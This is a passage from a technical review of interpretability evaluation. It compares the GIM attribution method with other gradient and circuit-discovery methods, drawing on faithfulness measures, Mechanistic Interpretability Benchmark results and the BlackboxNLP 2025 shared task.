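| 2 | 0.7 (+ sweet) | 0.3 (+ film) |
| 3 | 0.9 (+ film) | 0.6 (+ sweet) |
| 4 | 1.0 (+ a) | 1.0 (+ funny) |
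| Average | 0.75 (comprehensiveness) | 0.50 (sufficiency) |

A random ranking would average 0.625 on both measures, so even perfect attributions beat chance by only 0.125. In this additive model, the two scores sum to 1.25 for every ranking. The second measure gives new information only if the tokens interact.

An attribution method that agrees better with human judgement doesn't necessarily find the words that affect the model most. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights matched the passages people had marked better than LIME did, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered inputs. But removing the words LIME highlighted affected the model more, giving LIME a comprehensiveness score of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention.

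### GIM compared with other gradient methods

Edin and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on six datasets. The tasks were answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), checking claims against documents (FEVER and SciFact), judging the sentiment of movie reviews and tweets, and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). Each dataset had 199 to 300 examples, and the prompts called for a yes or no answer.

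The GIM paper compares GIM with gradient times input, integrated gradients, AttnLRP and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input instead of gradients. The paper had no version of AttnLRP for Gemma. Each cell in the table below shows comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Model and dataset | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
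| Gemma-2 2B, BoolQ | 0.09 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.11 | 0.41 / 0.37 | – | 0.59 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 2B, FEVER | 0.03 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.43 | – | 0.42 / −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, BoolQ | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.20 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, HateXplain | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.36 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.64 / 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, FEVER | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.51 |
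| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, FEVER | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.03 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.23 | 0.51 / 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B, Twitter | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.58 |

GIM clearly beats gradient times input almost everywhere. Integrated gradients is inconsistent across models. It has higher comprehensiveness than GIM on three of the six datasets in Gemma-2 2B, but scores between 0.00 and 0.03 on five of them in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. DeepLIFT wins on comprehensiveness only for tweets in Qwen-2.5 3B.

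AttnLRP's scores are much closer to GIM's. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset where the two can be compared, GIM has higher comprehensiveness on 17 and AttnLRP on 9, with 4 ties at two decimals, and GIM's average lead is only 0.005. On sufficiency, GIM does better on 21 and worse on 5, with an average lead of 0.03. Someone who already has AttnLRP working on their model would gain little by switching. GIM's practical advantage is larger for Gemma, where the alternatives in this comparison are much weaker.

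Edin and colleagues write that they sampled examples that every model answered correctly, but Llama-3.2 1B's reported accuracy on their 199 movie reviews is 49.75%, or 99 correct answers. That model labels every review positive. They argue that this doesn't matter because an explanation should be accurate whether or not the model solves the task. That is reasonable, but attributions for a model that always gives the same answer are a weak test of how well a method finds evidence.

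In three of the models, Edin and colleagues also scored the hidden vectors at each layer instead of the embeddings, using the layer's average vector as the replacement. GIM did best in the early layers, while EAP-IG was slightly better in the middle and late ones. They suggest this is because models use attention mainly in early layers, and most of GIM's changes are to attention.

### What each part of GIM contributes

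Edin and colleagues removed each change from the full method to find out which ones matter. On BoolQ with Gemma-2 2B, comprehensiveness fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the higher softmax temperature, to 0.37 without the frozen normalization and to 0.09 without the halving at products. Gradient times input also scores 0.09.

The study covers 30 combinations, from five of the models and all six datasets. Averaging the reported scores gives:

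| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Correcting attention self-repair, the problem that motivated GIM, accounts for little of the gain on this task. Without the higher temperature, GIM keeps about 97% of its improvement over the ordinary gradient in comprehensiveness and about 90% in sufficiency. The higher temperature sometimes hurts. On FEVER with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing it raised comprehensiveness from 0.51 to 0.62. It helped most clearly on HateXplain with Qwen-2.5 3B, where removing it lowered comprehensiveness from 0.63 to 0.50 and worsened sufficiency from 0.51 to 0.91.

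The other two changes work mainly in combination. When Edin and colleagues added each change alone to the ordinary gradient, halving raised average comprehensiveness from 0.38 to 0.49, but freezing raised it only to 0.39 and the temperature change lowered it to 0.37. Halving and freezing together raised it to 0.66. AttnLRP uses the same halving rule, which may be why its results are so similar to GIM's.

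Halving probably helps so much because the test is close to the case where halving is exact. Replacing a token's embedding removes most of the token's content and can change the queries, keys and values at its position all at once. A patch on a single edge is a different case, so halving might matter less there. Edin and colleagues ran the removal study on tokens because it takes less computation, and they expect the results to carry over to circuits because the gradients are the same. But a token's score combines its paths through queries, keys and values, while edge scores keep them separate. The temperature could matter more for the edges into queries and keys, where self-repair occurs, even if it hardly changes the ranking of tokens.

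### The choice of temperature

The temperature of 2 came from tests on FEVER and HateXplain with Gemma-2 2B, and both combinations are among the 42 in the main comparison. This could have favoured GIM on those two, but only slightly. The higher temperature raised comprehensiveness from 0.39 to 0.42 on FEVER, where integrated gradients still did better, and from 0.63 to 0.64 on HateXplain.

The later tests by Edin and colleagues covered temperatures from 1 to 100. On SciFact, raising the temperature from 2 to 100 changed comprehensiveness by at most 0.04 in all five models, although sufficiency in Qwen-2.5 1.5B worsened from 0.26 to 0.46. On movie reviews, comprehensiveness in the same model fell from 0.83 to 0.74. Most scores changed little even though the recomputed attention weights are almost uniform at a temperature of 100. This suggests that the ranking of tokens depends mostly on the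 path through the values, which the temperature doesn't affect.

The results for temperatures close to 2 are less reliable. On movie reviews, SciFact and tweets, the rows for 1.5 and 2.5 are identical in all ten columns, which is probably a copying error. We can't tell from them whether a temperature slightly below or above 2 would be better.

### Comparisons by other groups

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) supports the view that the path through the softmax matters little for ranking tokens. It compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues that freezes the attention weights, on 60 cases where a model gave a wrong answer. With both methods, perturbing the top-ranked tokens fixed the error in every case, after about two tokens on average, while the ordinary gradient failed in some cases. The sample is small, and a test that ends after about two tokens can't detect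 errors further down the ranking.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares integrated gradients with other attribution methods on Llama-3.1 8B, but doesn't include GIM or AttnLRP. One score measures performance when the tokens a method ranks highest are masked, and another measures how much performance those tokens recover. For integrated gradients, the gap between the two scores was 62 points on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage, but only 11 on IMDb movie reviews. The model still scored 81 on IMDb with the top tokens masked. Reviews often repeat their verdict, so the remaining words may have been enough for the model to classify the reviews.

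Papers that introduce a new attribution method usually report that it outperforms the methods they compare it with. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which adds second-order information to token scores, reports the best result on all five of its deletion and insertion measures. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its methods on six models but only seven prompts, which is too few for small differences between methods to mean much.

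The choice of measure can also change which method performs best. Some recent tests keep each part of the input with a probability that depends on its attribution score, instead of deleting whole tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that a method can then do better by giving high scores to many tokens, because more of the input survives. It proposes comparing methods at the same average probability of keeping the input. The test of Edin and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses only the tokens' ranking by attribution score and removes the same number of tokens for every method.

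### Deleted tokens make unnatural inputs

A prompt with half its words blanked out is unlike what the model normally processes. If the output changes, it may be because the model lost evidence or because it handles such prompts badly. *Noiser* (2025) argues that this problem is worse for text than for images, because replacing even one token or slightly changing an embedding can produce an abnormal input.

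According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), masking is a valid test only if the model was trained on masked contexts. Models such as BERT are trained this way and have a token that stands for missing text, but most models that generate text are not. GPT-2 has neither a mask token nor a padding token, so *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) used its end-of-text token instead. Whitespace is common in ordinary text, but long runs of it rarely appear in the middle of a question.

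The choice of replacement token can also favour particular methods. Edin and colleagues use whitespace both to compute GIM's scores and to test them, so GIM estimates the effect of the same change the test makes. AttnLRP, by contrast, in effect compares each embedding with zero. GIM's match with the test may explain part of its small lead over AttnLRP. Repeating the test with another replacement token would help show whether it does.

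Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues summarize a more basic objection from earlier work, that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. One could search directly for the token order with the highest comprehensiveness and present it as the explanation. A high score therefore shows mainly that a method agrees with the results of deleting tokens.

### Attainable scores differ between models

Suppose a second model also gives "a sweet funny film" an output of 1.0, but takes 0.7 from "funny", 0.2 from "sweet", 0.1 from "film" and nothing from "a". Perfect attributions get a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0.35, compared with 0.75 and 0.50 for the first model. The scores differ because the second model relies on fewer words, although the explanations are equally accurate. These numbers follow an example by Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues.

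Redundant words change the limits again and make the two measures conflict. Suppose either "sweet" or "funny" is enough for 0.7 of the output, and either "a" or "film" is enough for the other 0.3. A method can reach the highest possible comprehensiveness, 0.60, only by ranking "sweet" and "funny" first. It can reach the best possible sufficiency, 0.325, only by ranking one word from each pair first, such as "funny" and "film", but this ranking has the lowest possible comprehensiveness, also 0.325. No ranking is best on both measures because comprehensiveness rewards a method for finding every copy of the evidence, while sufficiency rewards it for finding one copy of each piece.

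Trained models differ just as much. On short Yelp reviews, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues searched all possible orders of the words. The upper limit on the score was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Their solution is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

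```
NAOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)
```

In the additive examples, a ranking for the first model that swaps "funny" and "sweet" gets 0.725, and so does a ranking for the second model that puts "film" before both words. After rescaling, the first score is (0.725 − 0.50) / 0.25 = 0.90 and the second is (0.725 − 0.35) / 0.55 = 0.68, so the more serious mistake gets the lower score. One of the formulas in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but the algorithm correctly subtracts the lower limit.

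Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the order of methods within one model. On AG-News, a set of news articles, the rank correlation between original and rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Comparisons between methods within each row of the GIM results are therefore probably reliable in this respect, though Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues tested only BERT-type models and GPT-2. Comparisons between rows are unreliable, so GIM's lower comprehensiveness on BoolQ for Gemma-2 9B (0.43) than for Llama-3.2 3B (0.72) doesn't show that its explanations of Gemma are worse.

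Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. An exact search tries every order, which is feasible only for about a dozen words. An approximate search that keeps the B best partial orders at each step takes about B · N² forward passes, where N is the input length. With B = 5, the approximate search took about a minute for 100 words in BERT, but AG-News needed B = 1,000. The BoolQ prompts in the GIM comparison average 1,184 tokens, so even B = 5 would take about seven million passes per prompt.

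A random ranking is a reference that takes much less computation because it needs no search, and DeYoung and colleagues reported one for every dataset. On FEVER, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.034, compared with 0.059 for gradients and 0.212 for LIME. The main GIM comparison includes no random ranking, so it's hard to tell whether a score such as 0.42 is far above chance. Such tests should include one, ideally averaged over several random orders, to show how much of a score comes merely from deleting text.

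## Scoring circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

As with token rankings, we have no known correct circuits to check against in a real model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, still allows a fair comparison by testing every method on the same models, prompts and counterfactuals. It measures how much of the model's behaviour their circuits recover. It also includes a random ranking of edges as a baseline, whereas the main comparison of token attributions had no random baseline.

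### Tasks, models and test sets

The circuit track has four tasks:

| Task | What the model must do | Models | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives the object | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits | Llama | 1,000 for each operation |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | Pick the colour of an object from four options, after the prompt has stated it | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 50 |
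| Science questions (ARC) | Answer a school science question with four options | Gemma and Llama on the easy set, Llama on the hard one | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |

Mueller and colleagues concentrate on cases where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, since a circuit for a task that the model can't do would explain little. This leaves 11 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one. (A fifth model has a circuit that is known in advance, and the benchmark scores it separately.)

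Each prompt is paired with one fixed counterfactual prompt that has a different right answer. The benchmark has training prompts for finding circuits, validation prompts for tuning a method, and two test sets of equal size, one public and one private. Researchers can run the public test set themselves. For the private one, they upload their edge scores or circuits to a leaderboard on Hugging Face, which evaluates them. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test prompts, so a circuit that works only for particular names would lose points there.

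MCQA is by far the smallest task, with 110 training prompts and 50 test prompts, so small differences between methods on it mean little.

### From edge scores to ten circuits

A method has to supply one score for every edge. The benchmark then does the following:

1. Rank the edges, by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.
2. Keep the top 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of them, which gives ten circuits.
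3. Run each circuit on the test prompts, with every edge outside it at its counterfactual value.
4. Compute the faithfulness score f of each circuit.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so its smallest circuit has about 32 edges and the one at 50% has about 16,000. The circuit at 100% is the full model, so its f is 1 by definition.

Some methods score whole components instead of edges. To compare the two kinds, the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only half of the dimensions of a component's output, each of those edges counts as half an edge. Counting edges this way usually puts component-level methods at a disadvantage, because edges that the task doesn't need use up part of their allowance.

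### Computing CPR and CMD

Let C_k be the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against k, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

```
CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk
CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk
```

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. With only ten circuits, the integrals have to be approximated. Edin and colleagues say they use the trapezoidal rule, which draws straight lines between the measured points. This is the same as a weighted sum of the measured values, where the weight for each circuit size is half the distance between its two neighbouring sizes.

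The table below applies this to an invented curve that rises above 1. It uses the same curve for both measures, although in the benchmark the two rankings usually produce different circuits.

| Edges kept | Weight | f | Weight × f | Weight × distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0 | 0.0000 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 0.0020 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| 0.5% | 0.0040 | 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 |
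| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.4 | 0.0030 | 0.0045 |
| 2% | 0.0200 | 0.6 | 0.0120 | 0.0080 |
| 5% | 0.0400 | 0.9 | 0.0360 | 0.0040 |
| 10% | 0.0750 | 1.2 | 0.0900 | 0.0150 |
| 20% | 0.2000 | 1.5 | 0.3000 | 0.1000 |
| 50% | 0.4000 | 1.4 | 0.5600 | 0.1600 |
| 100% | 0.2500 | 1.0 | 0.2500 | 0.0000 |
| Total | 0.9990 | | CPR = 1.25 | CMD = 0.30 |

If the curve stopped at 1 instead of rising above it, CPR would fall to 0.98 and CMD would improve to 0.02, so the two measures rank these curves in opposite order. When f never exceeds 1, CPR and CMD add up to about 1 and therefore carry the same information.

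With these weights, the lowest realistic CPR is about 0.25, not 0. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would get that CPR and a CMD of 0.75. Random edges on IOI in GPT-2 small score exactly 0.25 and 0.75, so even a random half of the model's edges recovers essentially nothing.

Small circuits barely affect CPR or CMD. The four sizes up to 1% of the edges have a combined weight of 0.014, while the 20% and 50% sizes together have 0.6. A method could fail completely at every size up to 1% and lose only 0.014 on either measure. In GPT-2 small, 20% is about 6,500 edges, far more than anyone could study by hand. For someone who wants a circuit small enough to interpret, f at that size is a better guide than CPR or CMD.

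### GIM against the standard methods

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with the methods that Mueller and colleagues had evaluated. These are the averages over the 11 combinations:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
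| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

The random ranking's average CMD is 0.72. The paper lists it as 0.75, which is the value for GPT-2 small, because the entries in that row are one column too far to the left.

On CPR, GIM beats all the other methods in this table for every combination of model and task. The gain over EAP-IG-inputs is largest for MCQA in Qwen (2.47 against 1.16) and smallest for arithmetic in Llama (1.09 against 0.99). Edin and colleagues write that the improvement is particularly pronounced on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic and ARC, but their results don't support this for arithmetic. GIM still leads when MCQA, which has a small test set, is excluded, with an average of 2.10 against 1.66 for EAP-IG-inputs.

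No method is clearly best on CMD. The published figures average 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.074 for GIM and 0.075 for EAP. GIM does better than EAP-IG-inputs on three combinations and worse on four, with four ties. These results therefore give no reason to expect GIM to match the full model's behaviour better than EAP-IG-inputs does, although GIM has the advantage of needing only one backward pass.

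Information flow routes, which trace information through the model by analysing attention patterns across the layers, do little better than chance. On IOI in Llama, their CPR is 0.09, below the 0.25 of circuits that recover nothing. Their circuits must therefore have a negative f at some sizes, which means they shift the output further towards the wrong name than full ablation does.

### Where GIM doesn't win

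Two slower methods, exact edge patching and Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), have scores on only three combinations, all in the smallest models. UGS uses gradient descent to learn a mask that removes as many edges as possible while keeping the model's behaviour. Each cell shows CPR, then CMD.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
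| UGS | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| GIM | 2.24 / 0.02 | 2.02 / 0.02 | 2.47 / 0.10 |

Exact patching has a slightly higher CPR than GIM on IOI in GPT-2. It takes too much compute to run on Gemma and Llama, so we don't know whether it would also beat GIM there. It scores well below GIM in both Qwen results, which suggests it would not.

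On IOI in Qwen, exact patching does much worse than EAP on CMD (0.49 against 0.15) but much better on CPR (1.21 against 0.26). EAP's CPR is no better than the random ranking's 0.28. Yet ranking the same EAP scores by absolute value gives circuits that are fairly close to the full model. EAP likely found many of the important edges but gave some of them the wrong sign, which would put edges that support the answer at the bottom of the signed ranking.

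UGS has one of the lowest CPRs on IOI in GPT-2, but its CMD is about as good as any other method's. Its two scores add up to 1, which suggests that its circuits rarely outperform the model. This is the intended result, since UGS trains its mask to preserve the model's behaviour, so the low CPR doesn't show that the method failed.

### The dispute over the two measures

A CPR as high as GIM's requires circuits that far outperform the full model. On IOI in Gemma, GIM's CPR is 3.54. The full model contributes 0.25 of that, so the smaller circuits must have an average f of (3.54 − 0.25) / 0.749, or about 4.4. In the earlier example, where the logit difference was 3.6 for the full model and −3.4 for the ablated one, an f of 4.4 would mean a logit difference of about 27.

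A circuit reaches such values by leaving out edges that work against the right answer. Leaving them out helps show which parts of the model support the answer, but a circuit with a logit difference of 27 doesn't explain why the model's is 3.6.

Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid and keep both measures. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) suggest using CPR to find circuits that make the model perform well. They recommend CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour.

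Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes a method for correctly detecting negative components, and they put their CMD results in an appendix. The ranking for CMD ignores signs, so an edge with a strong negative effect goes into the circuit early, which lowers f and raises CMD.

Whether it does depends on the other edges. Suppose a model has four edges whose effects simply add up to an f of 1. One method ranks them correctly by absolute effect, while another misses the negative edge and puts it last. The table shows f after each edge is added, with the average distance from 1 in brackets.

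| Effects of the edges | Correct ranking | Negative edge last |
|---|---|---|
| +1.3, −0.7, +0.3, +0.1 | 1.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 (0.20) | 1.3, 1.6, 1.7, 1.0 (0.40) |
| −0.8, +0.6, +0.6, +0.6 | −0.8, −0.2, 0.4, 1.0 (0.90) | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 1.0 (0.35) |

In the first model, detecting the negative edge improves CMD, because a circuit without that edge overshoots. The objection holds in the second model. The negative edge is the strongest there, and three positive edges are needed to offset it, so the correct ranking gets a much worse score.

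The benchmark results don't show how often the second case occurs. GIM has CMDs of 0.05 or less on IOI in all four models, so the penalty must be small there, even though GPT-2 is known to have strong negative heads on this task. On MCQA in Llama, GIM scores 0.21 and EAP scores 0.09; on the easy science questions, they score 0.16 and 0.11. A penalty for negative edges could explain these gaps, but so could ordinary errors in the scores. Plotting f for GIM's circuits at each size would help distinguish the two explanations, because such a penalty should produce unusually low values in the smaller circuits.

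Edin and colleagues also suggest that GIM leads on CPR because it distinguishes positive from negative edges better than other methods do. Only CPR uses the sign, so this would explain why the lead disappears on CMD. The case of EAP on IOI in Qwen is consistent with this, since GIM scores 2.02 there with the signed ranking, but the evidence is indirect. A more direct test would compare the signs of GIM's scores with those of exact joint effects for a sample of edges.

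The choice of measure should depend on the claim. CPR is relevant to the claim that certain edges support an answer, and GIM is the strongest of the fast methods by that measure. Reporting only CPR doesn't test whether a circuit explains how the model arrives at its output.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025, and Arad and colleagues describe the results. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. All the entries used counterfactual ablation. The organizers report private test set scores for the best method from each submission and for some variants.

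Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods in three ways:

- The parallel ensemble takes the mean of the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Mondorf and colleagues also tried a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum, but the plain mean worked best.
- The sequential ensemble uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Edge pruning then converges faster and refines the scores.
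- The hybrid ensemble takes the mean of all four, meaning the three gradient methods and the edge pruning that started from EAP-IG.

Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how edges are selected from them. They had noticed that the same edge can have a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others. Suppose an edge scores +4, −3, +3 and −3 on four prompts. The average is +0.25, but drawing four prompts at random with replacement could give +3, −3, −3 and −3, which average −1.5. They repeated such draws on the training data, which is called bootstrapping, and removed the edges whose average score didn't have a consistent sign.

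They also fill a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, and choose the rest by absolute value. For a circuit of 100 edges and a share of 60%, they take the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 40 with the largest absolute scores among the others. This is a compromise between the rankings that the benchmark normally uses for CPR and CMD. Finally, they use integer linear programming to choose all the edges at once, instead of building the circuit greedily.

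Brunello and colleagues scored paths from the input embeddings to the output logits instead of single edges. Their method removes or replaces the effect of one path without disturbing other paths that share some of its edges.

The table below shows the three combinations for which most of the entries have scores, again with CPR first and then CMD.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen |
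|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs (baseline) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Filter and new selection rules | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / – |

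The hybrid ensemble has the best CPR of the entries on all three. Arad and colleagues conclude that ensembles are promising, but they don't test why ensembles work. The usual explanation is that different methods make partly different errors, which cancel when one averages the scores. The parallel ensemble fits this on IOI, where it beats each of its three parts in both models. In Qwen it does so even though one part, EAP, is no better than chance on CPR. On MCQA, however, its CPR of 0.79 is below both EAP (0.85) and EAP-IG-inputs (1.16), so averaging doesn't always help.

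Arad and colleagues suggest that Nikankin and colleagues' filter acts as regularization. An edge with a strong but inconsistent effect can get into the circuit because of the particular training prompts, and then make the circuit worse on the test prompts. Removing such edges should make the circuit behave more like the full model.

The published scores are for the filter and the two new selection rules together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The combined method raised CPR over EAP-IG-inputs on seven of the nine combinations that Nikankin and colleagues entered. The CMD results against the same baseline are mixed, with three improvements, three ties and three losses, although Arad and colleagues call the CMD scores especially strong. One loss is large, with CMD for MCQA in Llama rising from 0.14 to 0.45. With only 110 training prompts, bootstrapping may have had too little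 data to separate stable edges from unstable ones, but MCQA shows no such loss in the other two models.

Path scoring did very well on IOI in GPT-2 but came close to chance on CPR in Qwen, so it is an exception to Arad and colleagues' statement that all submissions were better than or comparable to the strongest baselines.

The entries also differ in how many combinations they cover. GIM has results on all 11, Nikankin and colleagues on nine, and Mondorf and colleagues on only three. Coverage matters to anyone working with models of several billion parameters, because a method that scores best on GPT-2 may be too slow to use on larger models.

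### GIM and the shared-task entries

Whether GIM beats the hybrid ensemble on IOI in GPT-2 depends on the source. Edin and colleagues list the ensemble at 2.23, just below GIM's 2.24, whereas Arad and colleagues list it at 2.43. In the shared task's figures, the hybrid ensemble, the sequential ensemble and exact patching all score higher than GIM, and path scoring ties with it. In Qwen, GIM leads clearly in both papers, with 2.02 against 1.88 on IOI and 2.47 against about 1.2 on MCQA.

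The shared task's results also include attribution patching on whole components, which Edin and colleagues leave out of their comparison. It usually does badly. On IOI in GPT-2, for example, its CPR is 0.28. But on MCQA in Llama, the version with integrated gradients reaches 1.87, compared with 1.65 for GIM. With 50 test prompts, this difference may be due to chance. Even so, GIM has the best reported CPR there only among methods that score edges.

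### Who produced the scores

Edin and colleagues ran GIM themselves and say they used the public test set, while Arad and colleagues say their scores come from the private set. But the two papers report identical CPR scores, to two decimals, for exact patching, EAP and both versions of EAP-IG on every combination. At least one paper's description of its test set is therefore almost certainly wrong. If Edin and colleagues ran GIM on the public prompts and took the other scores from runs on the private ones, their comparison mixes two sets of examples. This should make little difference with 1,000 prompts but could matter with 50.

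Mueller and colleagues ran the standard methods, but they aren't entirely neutral, because they include Hanna and Belinkov, who developed EAP-IG with Pezzelle. In the shared task, the teams produced their own circuits but couldn't tune them on the prompts used for the final scores, because the test set was private. The shared task results are therefore somewhat stronger evidence than scores that researchers compute for their own method on a public set.

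Relevance patching also has results on the benchmark, but only for Llama. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applied the relevance patching rules to MIB's integrated-gradient methods and averaged over three random seeds. It reports the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on two. The scores for the other methods come from the original benchmark paper, which doesn't include GIM, so these results don't compare relevance patching with GIM. Some of the tasks also leave little room for improvement, since EAP-IG-inputs already has a CMD of 0.01 on IOI in Llama and 0.00 on arithmetic.

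Corti, the company where Edin and two of his co-authors work, announced that GIM had reached the top of the MIB leaderboard and called it more accurate than any other available method. The published averages support this for CPR among methods that can run on all the models. But EAP-IG-inputs is at least as good on CMD, and Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimates the effects of single components less accurately than plain attribution patching in most settings. The leaderboard is still open to new entries, so a claim to first place needs to include the date and the measure.

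## How evaluation choices change a faithfulness score

The benchmark fixes the prompts, the counterfactuals and the ablation for every entry, so its scores are comparable. Elsewhere, researchers make these choices themselves. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier circuit analyses, no two of which used quite the same method. They then kept one circuit fixed, the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, and varied the test. Depending on the test, the score could fall below 0% or rise well above 100%.

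### What an evaluator has to choose

Someone who wants to score a circuit has to settle at least six things:

- The unit of ablation, which may be components or edges.
- Token positions. The circuit can keep a head at every position, or only at the positions where the head is supposed to do its work.
- The replacement value, such as zero or a mean.
- The reference dataset that supplies the means or resampled values, including its size.
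- The output measure, such as the logit difference, the share of correct answers or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the full model.
- The order of averaging. One can average over the prompts and then take the ratio of circuit to model, or take the ratio for each prompt and then average.

Researchers can test a circuit by denoising instead of ablating everything outside it. They run the model on the counterfactual prompt and restore the circuit's components to their values from the original prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that this lets information from the original prompt travel along edges outside the circuit, because every later component can read the restored outputs. Denoising is therefore a weaker test of a circuit defined by specific edges.

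### One circuit under different tests

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole components. Their score of 87% came from means over about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues changed this test in several ways:

| Choice | Original test | Changed to | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of ablation | Components | Edges | Much higher |
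| Positions | Only those named in the circuit | All | Lower |
| Replacement | Mean | Resampled value | Lower |
| Reference set | About seven sentences per template | More sentences | Higher |
| Averaging | Before the ratio | After the ratio | Much higher |

The replacement and the reference set probably affect the score for the same reason. A mean and a resampled value both remove the names in the original prompt and keep whatever the reference sentences have in common. But a resampled value also brings in the details of one other sentence, such as the names "Gary" and "Nora", which can disturb the remaining heads. In a mean, these details partly cancel. If they vary independently, the amount left is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sentences, so about 38% remains with seven sentences and 10% with 100. A resampled value is like a mean over one sentence, so it should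 give the lowest score. Miller and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The gap between means and resampled values was statistically significant when they ablated components but not when they ablated edges.

The replacement can also push the output towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they ablated the whole model with means, it was right about a third of the time, as one would expect from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations indicated the other sport. The circuit also scored 0% with these replacements and did far better with means. (The researchers who identified this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't refute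 their claim.)

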